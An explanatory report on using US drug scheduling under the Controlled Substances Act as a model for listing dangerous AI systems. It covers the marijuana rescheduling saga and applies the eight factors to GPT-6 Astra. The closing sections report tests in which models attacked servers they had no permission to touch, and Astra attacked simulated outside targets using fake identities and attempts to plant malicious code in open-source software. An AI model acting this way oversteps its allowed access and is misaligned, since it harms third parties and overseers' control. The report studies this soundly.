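# Drug scheduling under the US Controlled Substances Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI systems

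## What is drug scheduling, and why compare AI systems with drugs?

Drug scheduling is how United States federal law controls dangerous drugs. In the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970, Congress set up five lists, or schedules, and gave executive agencies the power to add substances to them. A drug's schedule determines who may make, sell, possess or study it, and how severe the penalty is for doing so without permission.

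Scheduling is one answer to the problem of prohibiting things that nobody has made yet. If a statute names particular compounds, a chemist can slightly alter a molecule and sell a new compound that has much the same effect but that the statute does not cover. A statute that bans anything with a certain effect covers more, but makers, police and judges have to guess exactly what is banned. Lawmakers who want to ban dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. The systems that worry them most do not exist yet, and a developer can often change a system until it no longer fits a written definition.

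### How the Controlled Substances Act works

Before 1970, federal drug law consisted of many separate statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview prepared for Congress, traces this law back to nineteenth-century tariffs and labelling rules for drugs such as opium. The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 brought the domestic trade in narcotics under federal oversight, and later laws added marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens. The CSA replaced nearly all of these laws with a single framework. Congress wanted to keep dangerous drugs away from the public while keeping useful ones available to patients, and the same drug is often both dangerous and useful. Nearly half of Americans surveyed between 2017 and 2020 had taken a prescription drug in the previous 30 days, and 105,007 people died of overdoses in 2023.

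The schedules are separated by a drug's potential for abuse, whether it has an accepted medical use in the United States, and how strongly it causes dependence. For Schedule I, the third criterion is instead whether patients can take the drug safely even under medical supervision. These criteria come from section 202 of the Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970 (now 21 U.S.C. 812), the larger law that contains the CSA.

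| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Dependence or safety | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, in some cases with severe restrictions | Severe psychological or physical dependence | Cocaine |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
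| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Cough medicines with a little codeine |

A drug's schedule number reflects whether it has an accepted medical use, not only how dangerous it is. Cocaine and fentanyl are in Schedule II, below heroin in Schedule I, because both have an accepted medical use. Drugs in these two schedules have an equally high potential for abuse, so the schedules differ mainly in medical usefulness.

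The CSA generally covers only drugs that have been listed in its schedules. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco in the statute itself. Kratom, a tropical tree whose leaves can stimulate or sedate, was still unscheduled in January 2025, although the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that runs the system, regarded it as a "drug of concern".

Once a drug is listed, its makers and distributors must register with the DEA, keep records, admit inspectors and secure their stock. Makers of the most tightly controlled drugs must also stay within production quotas. Patients generally need a prescription. Making, distributing or possessing the drug outside this system is a crime, and traffickers can face long prison sentences. Doctors cannot prescribe Schedule I drugs. Researchers may work with them in federally approved studies, but nobody else may lawfully make,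 dispense or possess them.

Cannabis Law Report's *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist*, an essay on marijuana policy, argues that the DEA has only three real choices for a drug. It can shut off medical and commercial access and most research (Schedule I), permit medical use only (Schedules II to V), or leave the drug unscheduled and free of the CSA's controls. The essay argues that these options are incomplete. The gap would be more obvious for AI, because companies sell their models to the general public for every sort of purpose, and a scheme with nothing between a ban and something like a prescription would suit very few of them.

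A drug can come under control in five ways:

- Congress can list it by statute, as it did with anabolic steroids in 1990, without making any scientific findings.
- The DEA can list it by ordinary rulemaking, once the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has evaluated it, both agencies have weighed eight factors that the statute sets out, and the public has had the chance to comment and seek a hearing.
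- The DEA can put it in Schedule I for a limited time, by temporary order, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.
- The DEA must control it if a treaty obliges the United States to do so.
- Prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is an analogue, which roughly means that it is substantially similar to a drug in Schedule I or II and meant for human consumption.

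Congress wrote the original lists, but the DEA has made most of the changes since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025). The DEA cannot create a sixth schedule or impose controls that the statute does not authorise, so Congress has to legislate when none of the five schedules suits a drug.

The CSA also has separate lists of chemicals used to make drugs, such as ephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. Sellers of these chemicals must record and report their sales and limit how much each customer buys. The closest counterpart in AI would be the specialised chips developers use to train their systems.

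### The AI terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the largest models it exceeds 10^25, or ten trillion trillion.

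A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Some developers let anyone download this file, and such weights are called "open". Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a chemist has to make each new batch of a drug, and this difference matters for enforcement.

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. In an evaluation, the model attempts a task such as breaking into a simulated computer network. The result depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. A better harness can turn a poor score into a good one without any change to the weights. A regulator who wanted to list a dangerous "system" would have to decide whether to list the weights alone or the weights in a particular harness. Listing the weights might ban a model that is harmless in most settings, while listing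 the combination would encourage people to change the harness to avoid the ban.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that has proposed rules for such systems, said that producing them costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten firms in the United States do it. The risks it expected included systems that deceive their users and developers and systems that help people mount large cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. These few firms are far easier to monitor than an illicit drug trade with laboratories in many countries, at least until someone copies or publishes a model's weights.

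Artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Legal definitions differ, and small changes in wording can greatly change which systems they cover. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that only equalled people at most tasks would be covered by the summary's wording but might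 be legal under the newspaper's description. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. The British government has declined to back a comparable bill, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Why leave the decision to an agency?

Sanders and Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence outright but leave much of the rest of AI regulation to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of scientific and technical advisers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department would write the rules for AI development, review developers' plans in advance and decide whether a system could go into public use. Sanders told reporters that it was "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where AI may go next. If he is right, legislators do not know either, and their rules will need revising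 by someone who understands the technology and can act faster than Congress. Congress reasoned similarly about drugs when it designed the CSA to give scheduling decisions to agencies with the relevant expertise.

Because capability is hard to measure, drafters of AI rules usually use training compute as a proxy. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has examined compute thresholds and the term "frontier AI" as possible sources of misspecification, its name for a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose. A compute threshold stops serving its purpose once developers can get the same capability from less compute. An agency could then lower the threshold, but if it is set in a statute, only Congress can change it.

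The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an agency with the power to decide which models are safe enough for release would succumb to regulatory capture and politics, and would leave firms unsure of the law. It sees an especially high risk of political retaliation because people use AI to create expressive content. Cato's objection is to advance approval, and it is somewhat weaker against scheduling. The DEA cannot schedule a drug by ordinary rulemaking if HHS recommends against control, and it must make specific findings that it can defend in court. An agency could still abuse that process for political reasons, but it would first need another agency's cooperation and a record to support its decision.

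### Who has made the comparison before?

People who look to drug law for a model of AI regulation usually have in mind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that approves medicines. Cato criticizes this kind of "FDA for AI". A company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, whereas the CSA does not control a new substance until someone schedules it or shows that it is an analogue. An approval system for AI would hold back every new frontier model until its developer had satisfied the regulator, while a scheduling system would hold back only the models that an agency had found to be dangerous. The agency would be responsible for identifying those models.

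Other writers use different precedents. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* uses nuclear treaties as its model because, it argues, they succeeded by banning concrete precursors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could equal human reasoning.) *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranks about a dozen bodies of US law that the government might use to oversee AI, from the Defense Production Act down to the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls listed pathogens and toxins. The ranking in its abstract does not include the CSA, which is unsurprising because the CSA covers a "drug or other substance" and software is neither. The DEA therefore could not add an AI model to Schedule I, though the CSA could serve as a pattern for a new statute.

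The closest thing to drug schedules is a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. *RTFB*, by thezvi, examines the bill clause by clause. The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of "concern". Tier 1 systems have no capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and tier 2 systems have a small chance of acquiring at least one such capability. A system "initially" counts as tier 1 if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. This threshold is a provisional approximation to the lasting definition, which is based on danger, much as the CSA combines general criteria with a list that can change. The resemblance is structural, though, and the clauses on the tiers do not invoke drug law.

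No published proposal appears to work out the comparison with drug scheduling in full. In this report, an "AI schedule" is a hypothetical law under which an agency adds AI systems to a list of prohibited or controlled systems. Claims about how one would operate are inferences from drug law unless the text names an author.

### Three tests for an AI schedule

An agency needs to be able to identify what it wants to ban. A forensic chemist can work out a compound's structure from a sample, and that structure is the same wherever the compound is found. Nobody can yet determine a model's dangers by examining its weights. Keep the Future Human, an essay against building superintelligence, calls for limits that are hard and as unambiguous as possible. It acknowledges that for complex, unpredictable software this looks at first like a "virtually impossible problem".

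Ordinary drug scheduling takes months or years, which may be too slow for AI. Regulators can tolerate some delay with drugs because a new drug usually harms people one at a time, and the early cases serve as a warning. Some of the feared harms from AI might come without warning. The lawyer who favours the nuclear model therefore rejects any ban that defines its target as whatever leads to human extinction, because nothing would fall under the ban until it was too late.

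Whether the government could enforce the prohibition and defend it in court depends partly on how much judges defer to the agency in charge. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice Elena Kagan had worried at oral argument that this would weaken the government's ability to deal with AI, as the Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* recounts. The CSA is partly protected because a separate clause makes the DEA's findings of fact conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, and the Congressional Research Service expects that clause to keep its force. Congress could copy it into an AI statute. Judges would then have to accept an agency's well-supported finding about what a system did in a test, but they would still decide for themselves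 what a word like "superintelligence" means.

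## Who decides that a drug is dangerous, and on what findings?

HHS evaluates the science and the DEA makes the rule, and in the ordinary process neither can bring a drug under control without the other. Sections 811 and 812 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code give these roles to the Attorney General and the Secretary of HHS, but both have delegated the work. The DEA acts for the Attorney General. Within HHS, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the FDA leads the evaluation with the agreement of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and the Assistant Secretary for Health makes the recommendation.

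### Ordinary scheduling, step by step

The DEA can start the process itself, HHS can ask it to start, or any interested party can petition it. The process is much the same for adding a drug to a schedule, moving it to a different schedule or removing it from control.

The DEA gathers data on the drug, then asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation on whether the drug belongs in a schedule and, if so, which one. The Act requires HHS to answer in writing within a "reasonable time" but sets no specific deadline.

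HHS and the DEA must both consider eight factors. HHS covers five of them fully. For the other three, which concern how people abuse the drug, HHS has to cover only the scientific and medical aspects, and the DEA supplies the rest from sources such as police seizures.

| Factor | What the agencies look at | HHS's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actual or relative potential for abuse | Whether people take the drug for its effects without medical advice, or probably would, and how it compares with other drugs | Scientific and medical aspects |
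| 2. Pharmacological effect | What the drug does in the body, such as which receptors it acts on and whether laboratory animals will work to get more of it | All |
| 3. State of scientific knowledge | How well researchers understand the drug, including its chemistry | All |
| 4. History and current pattern of abuse | Who has taken the drug, in what way and since when | Scientific and medical aspects |
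| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many people abuse the drug, for how long and with what consequences | Scientific and medical aspects |
| 6. Risk to public health | Harms such as overdoses, poisonings and visits to emergency departments | All |
| 7. Dependence liability | Whether users develop cravings, or withdrawal symptoms when they stop | All |
| 8. Immediate precursor | Whether makers can turn the substance directly into a drug that is already on the schedules | All |

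Congress did not weight the factors or set a score that a drug must reach. The agencies must consider the factors before making the findings about abuse, medical use and dependence that separate the five schedules. The findings are a stricter requirement than the factors, because the DEA may not put a drug in a schedule without making the findings for that schedule.

Once the DEA has HHS's evaluation, it decides whether all the data amount to substantial evidence that the drug's potential for abuse warrants control. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough, even if another reasonable person would not. If the DEA finds such evidence, it must open proceedings. It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites comments and offers interested parties a hearing.

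At the hearing, an administrative law judge, who works at the DEA but hears cases independently, takes testimony, allows cross-examination and recommends a decision. The DEA's Administrator may reject the recommendation but must justify the final rule with evidence from the record. Anyone harmed by the rule then has 30 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it.

Congress created a faster scheduling process for new medicines in 2015. When HHS recommends Schedule II, III, IV or V for a new medicine with abuse potential, the DEA must issue a rule within 90 days of the recommendation or the medicine's approval, whichever comes later. The rule takes effect immediately, and the DEA considers comments and hearing requests afterwards.

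### How far does HHS bind the DEA?

The DEA must accept HHS's recommendations on scientific and medical matters. If HHS finds that a drug causes only mild withdrawal, the DEA cannot start a rulemaking on the premise that withdrawal is severe. The DEA also may not control a drug if HHS recommends leaving it uncontrolled, regardless of the police evidence.

Even if HHS recommends controlling a drug, however, the DEA may conclude that the evidence does not justify it. HHS's recommended schedule does not bind the DEA either, though the scientific findings behind it do. In April 2024 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions executive agencies follow, concluded that even these findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins. After that, in its view, the DEA must give them significant deference but can weigh them against the evidence presented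 at the hearing.

Congress divided the power this way because doctors and scientists objected in 1970 to giving the Attorney General, the country's chief prosecutor, the last word on medical questions. Representative Tim Lee Carter, a physician, said the House bill resolved this concern by binding the Attorney General to the health secretary's recommendations. He thought the result balanced the interests of science and law enforcement.

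The Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General skip the usual findings and procedures when a treaty obliges the United States to control a drug. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the DEA must still consult the health department if the treaty leaves a choice of schedules. The court cited Congress's "intense concern" with preserving the health department's role. The government now doubts this ruling. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a final rule on medical marijuana, criticises the court for relying on floor debates rather than the statute's plain text.

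### What is an "accepted medical use"?

Congress did not define "potential for abuse" or "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". An appeals court remarked in 1987 that "United States" was the only part of the Schedule I criteria that Congress had expressly defined. The law professor Alex Kreit describes in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (2026) how the DEA wrote its own strict definitions.

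The DEA at first treated accepted medical use as meaning FDA approval, until the 1987 decision, a case about MDMA (ecstasy), rejected that reading. Since 1992 it has applied a test with five parts, and a drug must pass all of them:

- The drug's chemistry is known and reproducible.
- Adequate studies show that it is safe.
- Adequate and well-controlled studies show that it works.
- Qualified experts accept it.
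- The scientific evidence is widely available.

Marijuana fails the chemistry requirement because the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain. Growers can standardise one strain, but the schedule lists the plant as a whole. The test also requires well-controlled studies. In practice these are the kind of randomised trials that a company runs to win FDA approval, and few organisations will pay for such trials of a plant. State laws that allow doctors to recommend marijuana do not count under the test, so a drug could have millions of patients and still have no accepted medical use.

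The DEA drew on the House committee's report on the 1970 bill to interpret "potential for abuse". The report suggested several signs: users endangering themselves or others, diversion of the drug from lawful channels, people taking it on their own initiative rather than on medical advice, and a close resemblance in effect to a drug already known for abuse. The DEA put great weight on how many people take a drug on their own initiative, repeatedly citing the "large number of individuals using marijuana on a regular basis" as a sign of high abuse potential.

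Under this measure, a mild drug with many users can score worse than a dangerous drug with few. The measure also makes marijuana hard to reclassify, because marijuana has been the most widely used illegal drug in the country for decades.

### Fifty years of petitions

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, partly because the health department advised keeping it there until ongoing studies were complete. Two years later, an advocacy group, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML), made the first request to remove it. The case lasted 22 years and produced four appellate opinions.

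In 1988 the DEA's administrative law judge recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II, and the DEA's head rejected the recommendation the following year. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1991 because a Schedule I drug could not have met some of the criteria the DEA was using. The DEA responded with the five-part test, and in 1994 the court upheld its refusal to move marijuana. The DEA turned down further requests in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

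President Biden ordered a new review of marijuana's scheduling in October 2022. On August 29, 2023, HHS recommended Schedule III. It did so by dropping the DEA's definitions.

To decide whether marijuana had an accepted medical use, HHS applied a new two-part test. HHS asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of its medical use under state-authorised programmes, and whether credible scientific evidence supported at least one of those uses. It answered yes to both.

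HHS also treated abuse differently. It acknowledged that marijuana was the most frequently used of the illicit drugs it compared, and that 30 percent of nonmedical users took it on 20 or more days a month. But it gave more weight to what happened to those users. On measures such as overdose deaths, emergency visits and serious substance use disorders, marijuana ranked among the lowest of the drugs, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine typically ranked among the highest. HHS judged marijuana withdrawal to be about as severe as tobacco withdrawal and relatively mild compared with alcohol withdrawal.

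The two agencies now had incompatible tests, and the Justice Department had to choose between them. In April 2024, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the DEA's five-part test was too narrow because it left out medical use under state programmes, and that HHS's test was legally sufficient. The following month, Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. He signed the proposal himself, although attorneys general had delegated scheduling to the DEA since 1973. According to the proposal, the DEA had not yet decided which schedule was appropriate.

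The DEA planned a hearing for January 2025. The judge postponed it while some participants pursued an appeal within the agency, and it never took place. On December 18, 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the rulemaking as quickly as the law allowed.

### The position in late 2026

The Justice Department responded in April 2026, when Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved medical marijuana to Schedule III immediately and ordered a new hearing on other marijuana.

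Blanche used the treaty exception for medical marijuana. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires the United States to control cannabis, and the CSA lets the Attorney General choose the schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting a treaty obligation. Blanche therefore needed no hearing or findings, but he did rely on HHS's 2023 evaluation when he chose Schedule III, which also satisfied the 1977 ruling. The DEA had used the same exception in 2018 to put certain approved medicines containing cannabidiol, a compound from the cannabis plant, in Schedule V.

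The new rule covers marijuana in FDA-approved products and marijuana that a state has licensed for medical purposes. All other marijuana stays in Schedule I, so two identical plants can be in different schedules if only one grower has a licence. An AI schedule could likewise permit a model in a licensed laboratory and ban the same weights elsewhere.

The hearing on the remaining marijuana opened on June 29 and closed in July after eleven days of testimony. High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* reports that the DEA admitted seven outside parties, all of whom opposed rescheduling. The DEA told at least some supporters who had applied that they did not qualify, because the proposed rule would not leave them "adversely affected or aggrieved". That left the government to defend the proposal, including the DEA, which had rejected rescheduling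 for decades.

The judge, Derek Julius, was due to issue his recommendation when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on September 23. It found that neither the DEA nor the FDA had comprehensive written procedures for scheduling drugs. National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) notes that GAO wanted the FDA to write down, among other things, its criteria for comparing drugs' potential for abuse. GAO did not fault the marijuana evaluation itself, but three of the opponents asked to add the report to the record, and Julius paused the case on September 29.

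The judge later refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony but allowed further briefs (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The parties had filed them by November 6 (Tom Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). The judge's recommendation was still pending in mid-November. Once he issues it, the parties can file objections, the DEA's Administrator must decide, and the losing parties can challenge the decision in court.

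Reisman (2026), in *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*, reports that opponents of the medical rule asked the D.C. Circuit in November to reverse it, arguing that the process was unlawful. Both sides proposed a timetable that makes final briefs due on February 19, 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026). Meanwhile, the DEA has issued its first registrations, to more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to the FDA Law Blog (2026).

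### Why is it hard to move a drug down?

HHS and the DEA must agree on any change made through the ordinary process, so if they disagree, a drug's legal status doesn't change. A new drug therefore stays legal, while marijuana stayed banned because Congress had already put it in Schedule I. Until 2023, HHS also supported keeping marijuana in Schedule I, having evaluated it under the DEA's definitions.

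The same would be true of AI systems that Congress named in a statute's initial list. A system that turned out to be safe, or that became safe through better safeguards, would stay on the list until both agencies agreed to move it. Congress could avoid this by giving the original entries an expiry date, which it did not do in the CSA.

The marijuana case also depended far more on definitions than on new evidence about the drug. Kreit, who thinks the DEA's tests were wrong, observes that HHS had changed the tests, while marijuana use had not plummeted and the plant's chemistry had not suddenly become reproducible. Opponents of rescheduling agree that the tests changed but draw the opposite conclusion. MMJ International Holdings' *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes With Government Not Meeting Its Burden* (2026), a press release from a company that develops cannabinoid medicines, claims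 that officials outside the FDA's scientific staff imposed the new test in July 2023, about ten months into the review. It also says that the head of the FDA's controlled substance staff testified that marijuana "would not have passed" the older test. The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) says that the FDA told GAO it had never meant the two-part test to be the standard.

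MMJ is not neutral, since cheap state-licensed marijuana could compete with its products, but its account of the testimony fits what Kreit says about the five-part test, which marijuana could not pass. If its account of the timing is also right, HHS changed the criteria partway through an evaluation that everyone knew was politically important. The DEA had likewise written the old criteria for itself in the middle of the marijuana litigation, so the timing doesn't make the new ones worse, but each side can plausibly accuse the other of choosing a definition to get a result.

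Courts may settle the matter. A court upheld the DEA's test in 1994, when Chevron deference still applied. Kreit argues that the DEA will probably have to give up its approach now that this deference has ended and the agencies disagree. He also thinks material he found in the history of the drug laws undermines the DEA's definition.

An AI statute would risk the same problem if it left a phrase such as "dangerous capability" undefined. The enforcing agency would write the definition, probably a strict one, and developers would spend years contesting it instead of the evidence about their models.

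### Danger and usefulness on one scale

Critics also object that the schedules rank drugs by danger and by medical usefulness at the same time. A fairly safe drug with no accepted medical use fits the criteria poorly, because its low potential for abuse points to Schedule IV or V, but every schedule below I requires an accepted medical use. The DEA holds that a controlled drug with no accepted medical use must go in Schedule I. The law professor Robert Mikos disputes this in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (2024). As Kreit summarises his argument, both the DEA's and HHS's tests for medical use are flawed, and the DEA should stop insisting on Schedule I for every drug that fails the medical-use test.

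When HHS compared marijuana with other drugs, it found that their order by harm did not consistently match their order in the schedules. HHS attributed this to differences between classes of drugs and between the groups of people who take them, and instead relied on an overall judgment of the data. Kreit suggests that reformers could use the same findings to argue for a schedule lower than III.

Officials have struggled to explain the ranking in public. In 2015, when marijuana and heroin were in the same schedule, a reporter asked Chuck Rosenberg, then head of the DEA, whether marijuana was as dangerous as heroin. He replied, "Probably not. I'm not an expert." A week later he conceded that heroin was clearly more dangerous. The legal criteria do not require drugs in the same schedule to be equally dangerous, but people naturally assume they are.

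Moving a drug down the scale does not solve the problem, because the lower schedules are all designed for medicines that doctors prescribe. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that even if all marijuana went into Schedule III, recreational use would remain a federal crime. Some mandatory prison sentences would also stay the same, because Congress tied them to the quantity of marijuana rather than its schedule. The largest immediate benefit for sellers would be the ordinary business deductions that tax law denies to companies trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs. Mikos has argued elsewhere that rescheduling would bring the marijuana industry no meaningful benefits.

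The April 2026 rule shows how much an agency has to improvise when no schedule fits. Patients do not get state-licensed marijuana on prescription, so the rule accepts a practitioner's certificate instead. To satisfy the treaty, it adds production quotas and import permits, which Schedule III does not normally require for every drug. It also creates a special registration route for state-licensed businesses. Selling the product across state lines may still be illegal, because the FDA has not approved marijuana as a medicine. Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) calls the resulting system "hugely inefficient". The DEA has in effect created a sixth category inside Schedule III, and the D.C. Circuit has not yet decided whether the order that did so was lawful.

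Under an AI schedule, an agency could grade a system by how much harm it could do and decide separately who may use it and under what conditions. A model that was very good at finding flaws in software might then get the highest danger grade and still be available to the people who defend computer networks.

### Is the division of labour worth keeping?

The best argument for two agencies is that they know different things and have different interests. The DEA sees what traffickers sell and what police seize, but its main job is enforcement, and it gains authority with each drug it controls. HHS understands pharmacology and has reason to care about patients who might lose a useful medicine. Requiring HHS's agreement makes it harder for the DEA to ban a drug on weak evidence. In 2017, for example, HHS recommended Schedule I for two of kratom's active compounds, but it withdrew the recommendation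 the following year because the evidence was poor.

The two agencies usually seem to work together without trouble, according to GAO figures reported by High Times. The DEA took scheduling actions on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and the DEA considered one in every case. By the end of 2025, it had reached a final decision on 84 of those 95, and all 84 agreed with HHS.

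This record is good evidence that the DEA does not ignore HHS, but weaker evidence that HHS restrains the DEA, since the agencies would also agree every time if HHS approved whatever the DEA wanted to control. The figures leave out marijuana, the hardest case of the period, because it had no final decision. The division of labour also did not apply to the other 113 substances, more than half of the total, because the DEA acted on them by routes that require no HHS evaluation, such as temporary orders.

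The marijuana case partly supports dividing the decision between two agencies. The DEA had refused for half a century to reschedule marijuana, and that began to change only when HHS, which has its own legal role, looked at the evidence differently. A single agency would have had nobody to contradict it. But HHS did not use its independence until 2023, after a president had asked for a review, so even with the power to disagree, the scientific agency's leaders still have to be willing to do so.

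An AI schedule built on this model would need a technical body in HHS's role, with staff who could test models and the power to veto listings that the tests did not support. Congress would have to specify which questions that body decides. The CSA gives HHS authority over "scientific and medical matters" but does not specify whether these include the meaning of "accepted medical use", and HHS and the DEA still disagree on that question.

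## What findings could place an AI system on a list?

Congress wrote the CSA's eight factors for drugs. An agency deciding whether to list an AI system could keep some of the factors almost unchanged but would need substitutes for others. It could not assess two of the factors until a developer had released the system.

| Drug factor | Question for an AI system | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
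| 1. Potential for abuse | How much could the system help someone do serious harm, or do unprompted, compared with systems already available? | Partly: "abuse" has to include actions that no user requested |
| 2. Pharmacological effect | What can the system do in tests, and with which tools? | No: measured capability replaces it |
| 3. State of scientific knowledge | How well do researchers understand the system, and how reliable are the tests? | Yes |
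| 4. History and current pattern of abuse | Who has misused the system, and has it acted without permission? | Fails before release |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many incidents have there been, and how much damage did they do? | Fails before release |
| 6. Risk to public health | What harm could the system do to the public? | Yes, if "health" becomes "safety" |
| 7. Dependence liability | Can the people running the system see what it is doing and stop it? | No: controllability replaces it |
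| 8. Immediate precursor | Could someone turn it directly into a listed system, for example by training it further? | Yes, but "directly" is harder to define |

The first factor changes for AI because a drug does nothing until somebody takes it, while an AI agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

Some people come to depend emotionally on chatbots, much as others depend on drugs, but an agency worried about cyberattacks or weapons would learn little from that. An operator's inability to stop a system is the nearest equivalent to being unable to quit a drug.

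### GPT-6 Astra under the eight factors

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), rates the model Critical, OpenAI's highest level, for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry.

The strongest evidence concerns capability (factor 2). OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised the work for safety but gave no hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, although the version it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, Astra found, within 12 hours, a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

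Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results could lead to a long argument at a hearing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A developer fighting a listing would ask whether one browser and one operating system are "many", and whether OpenAI and Irregular mean the same thing by "hardened".

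The biological evidence is less direct. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat, and it based the thresholds on how well human experts did.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
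| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still know the answers. Astra passes three of the four thresholds when refusals are counted this way, and two on its raw scores. The company calls the thresholds "indicative" and describes Astra's High rating as a precaution.

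Factor 1 includes the likelihood that a system will do harm unprompted, and testers disagree about how likely Astra is to do so. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking problems and planted the answer on a nearby server that the models had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra a difficult simulated hacking exercise in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models generated the results of Astra's actions. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and attacked simulated outside targets. Its methods included using fake identities and trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets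 in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI later reported that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Astra therefore looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in AISI's. AISI's own simulations also produced two very different rates for Astra, 12% and 29.2%, and an agency would have to explain which it relied on and why.

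Astra had no history of public misuse on its release date, so there was little evidence to assess under factors 4 and 5. OpenAI instead took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra would have continued them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for Sol. The simulation provides useful evidence about accidents at work, but little about how criminals would use the model.

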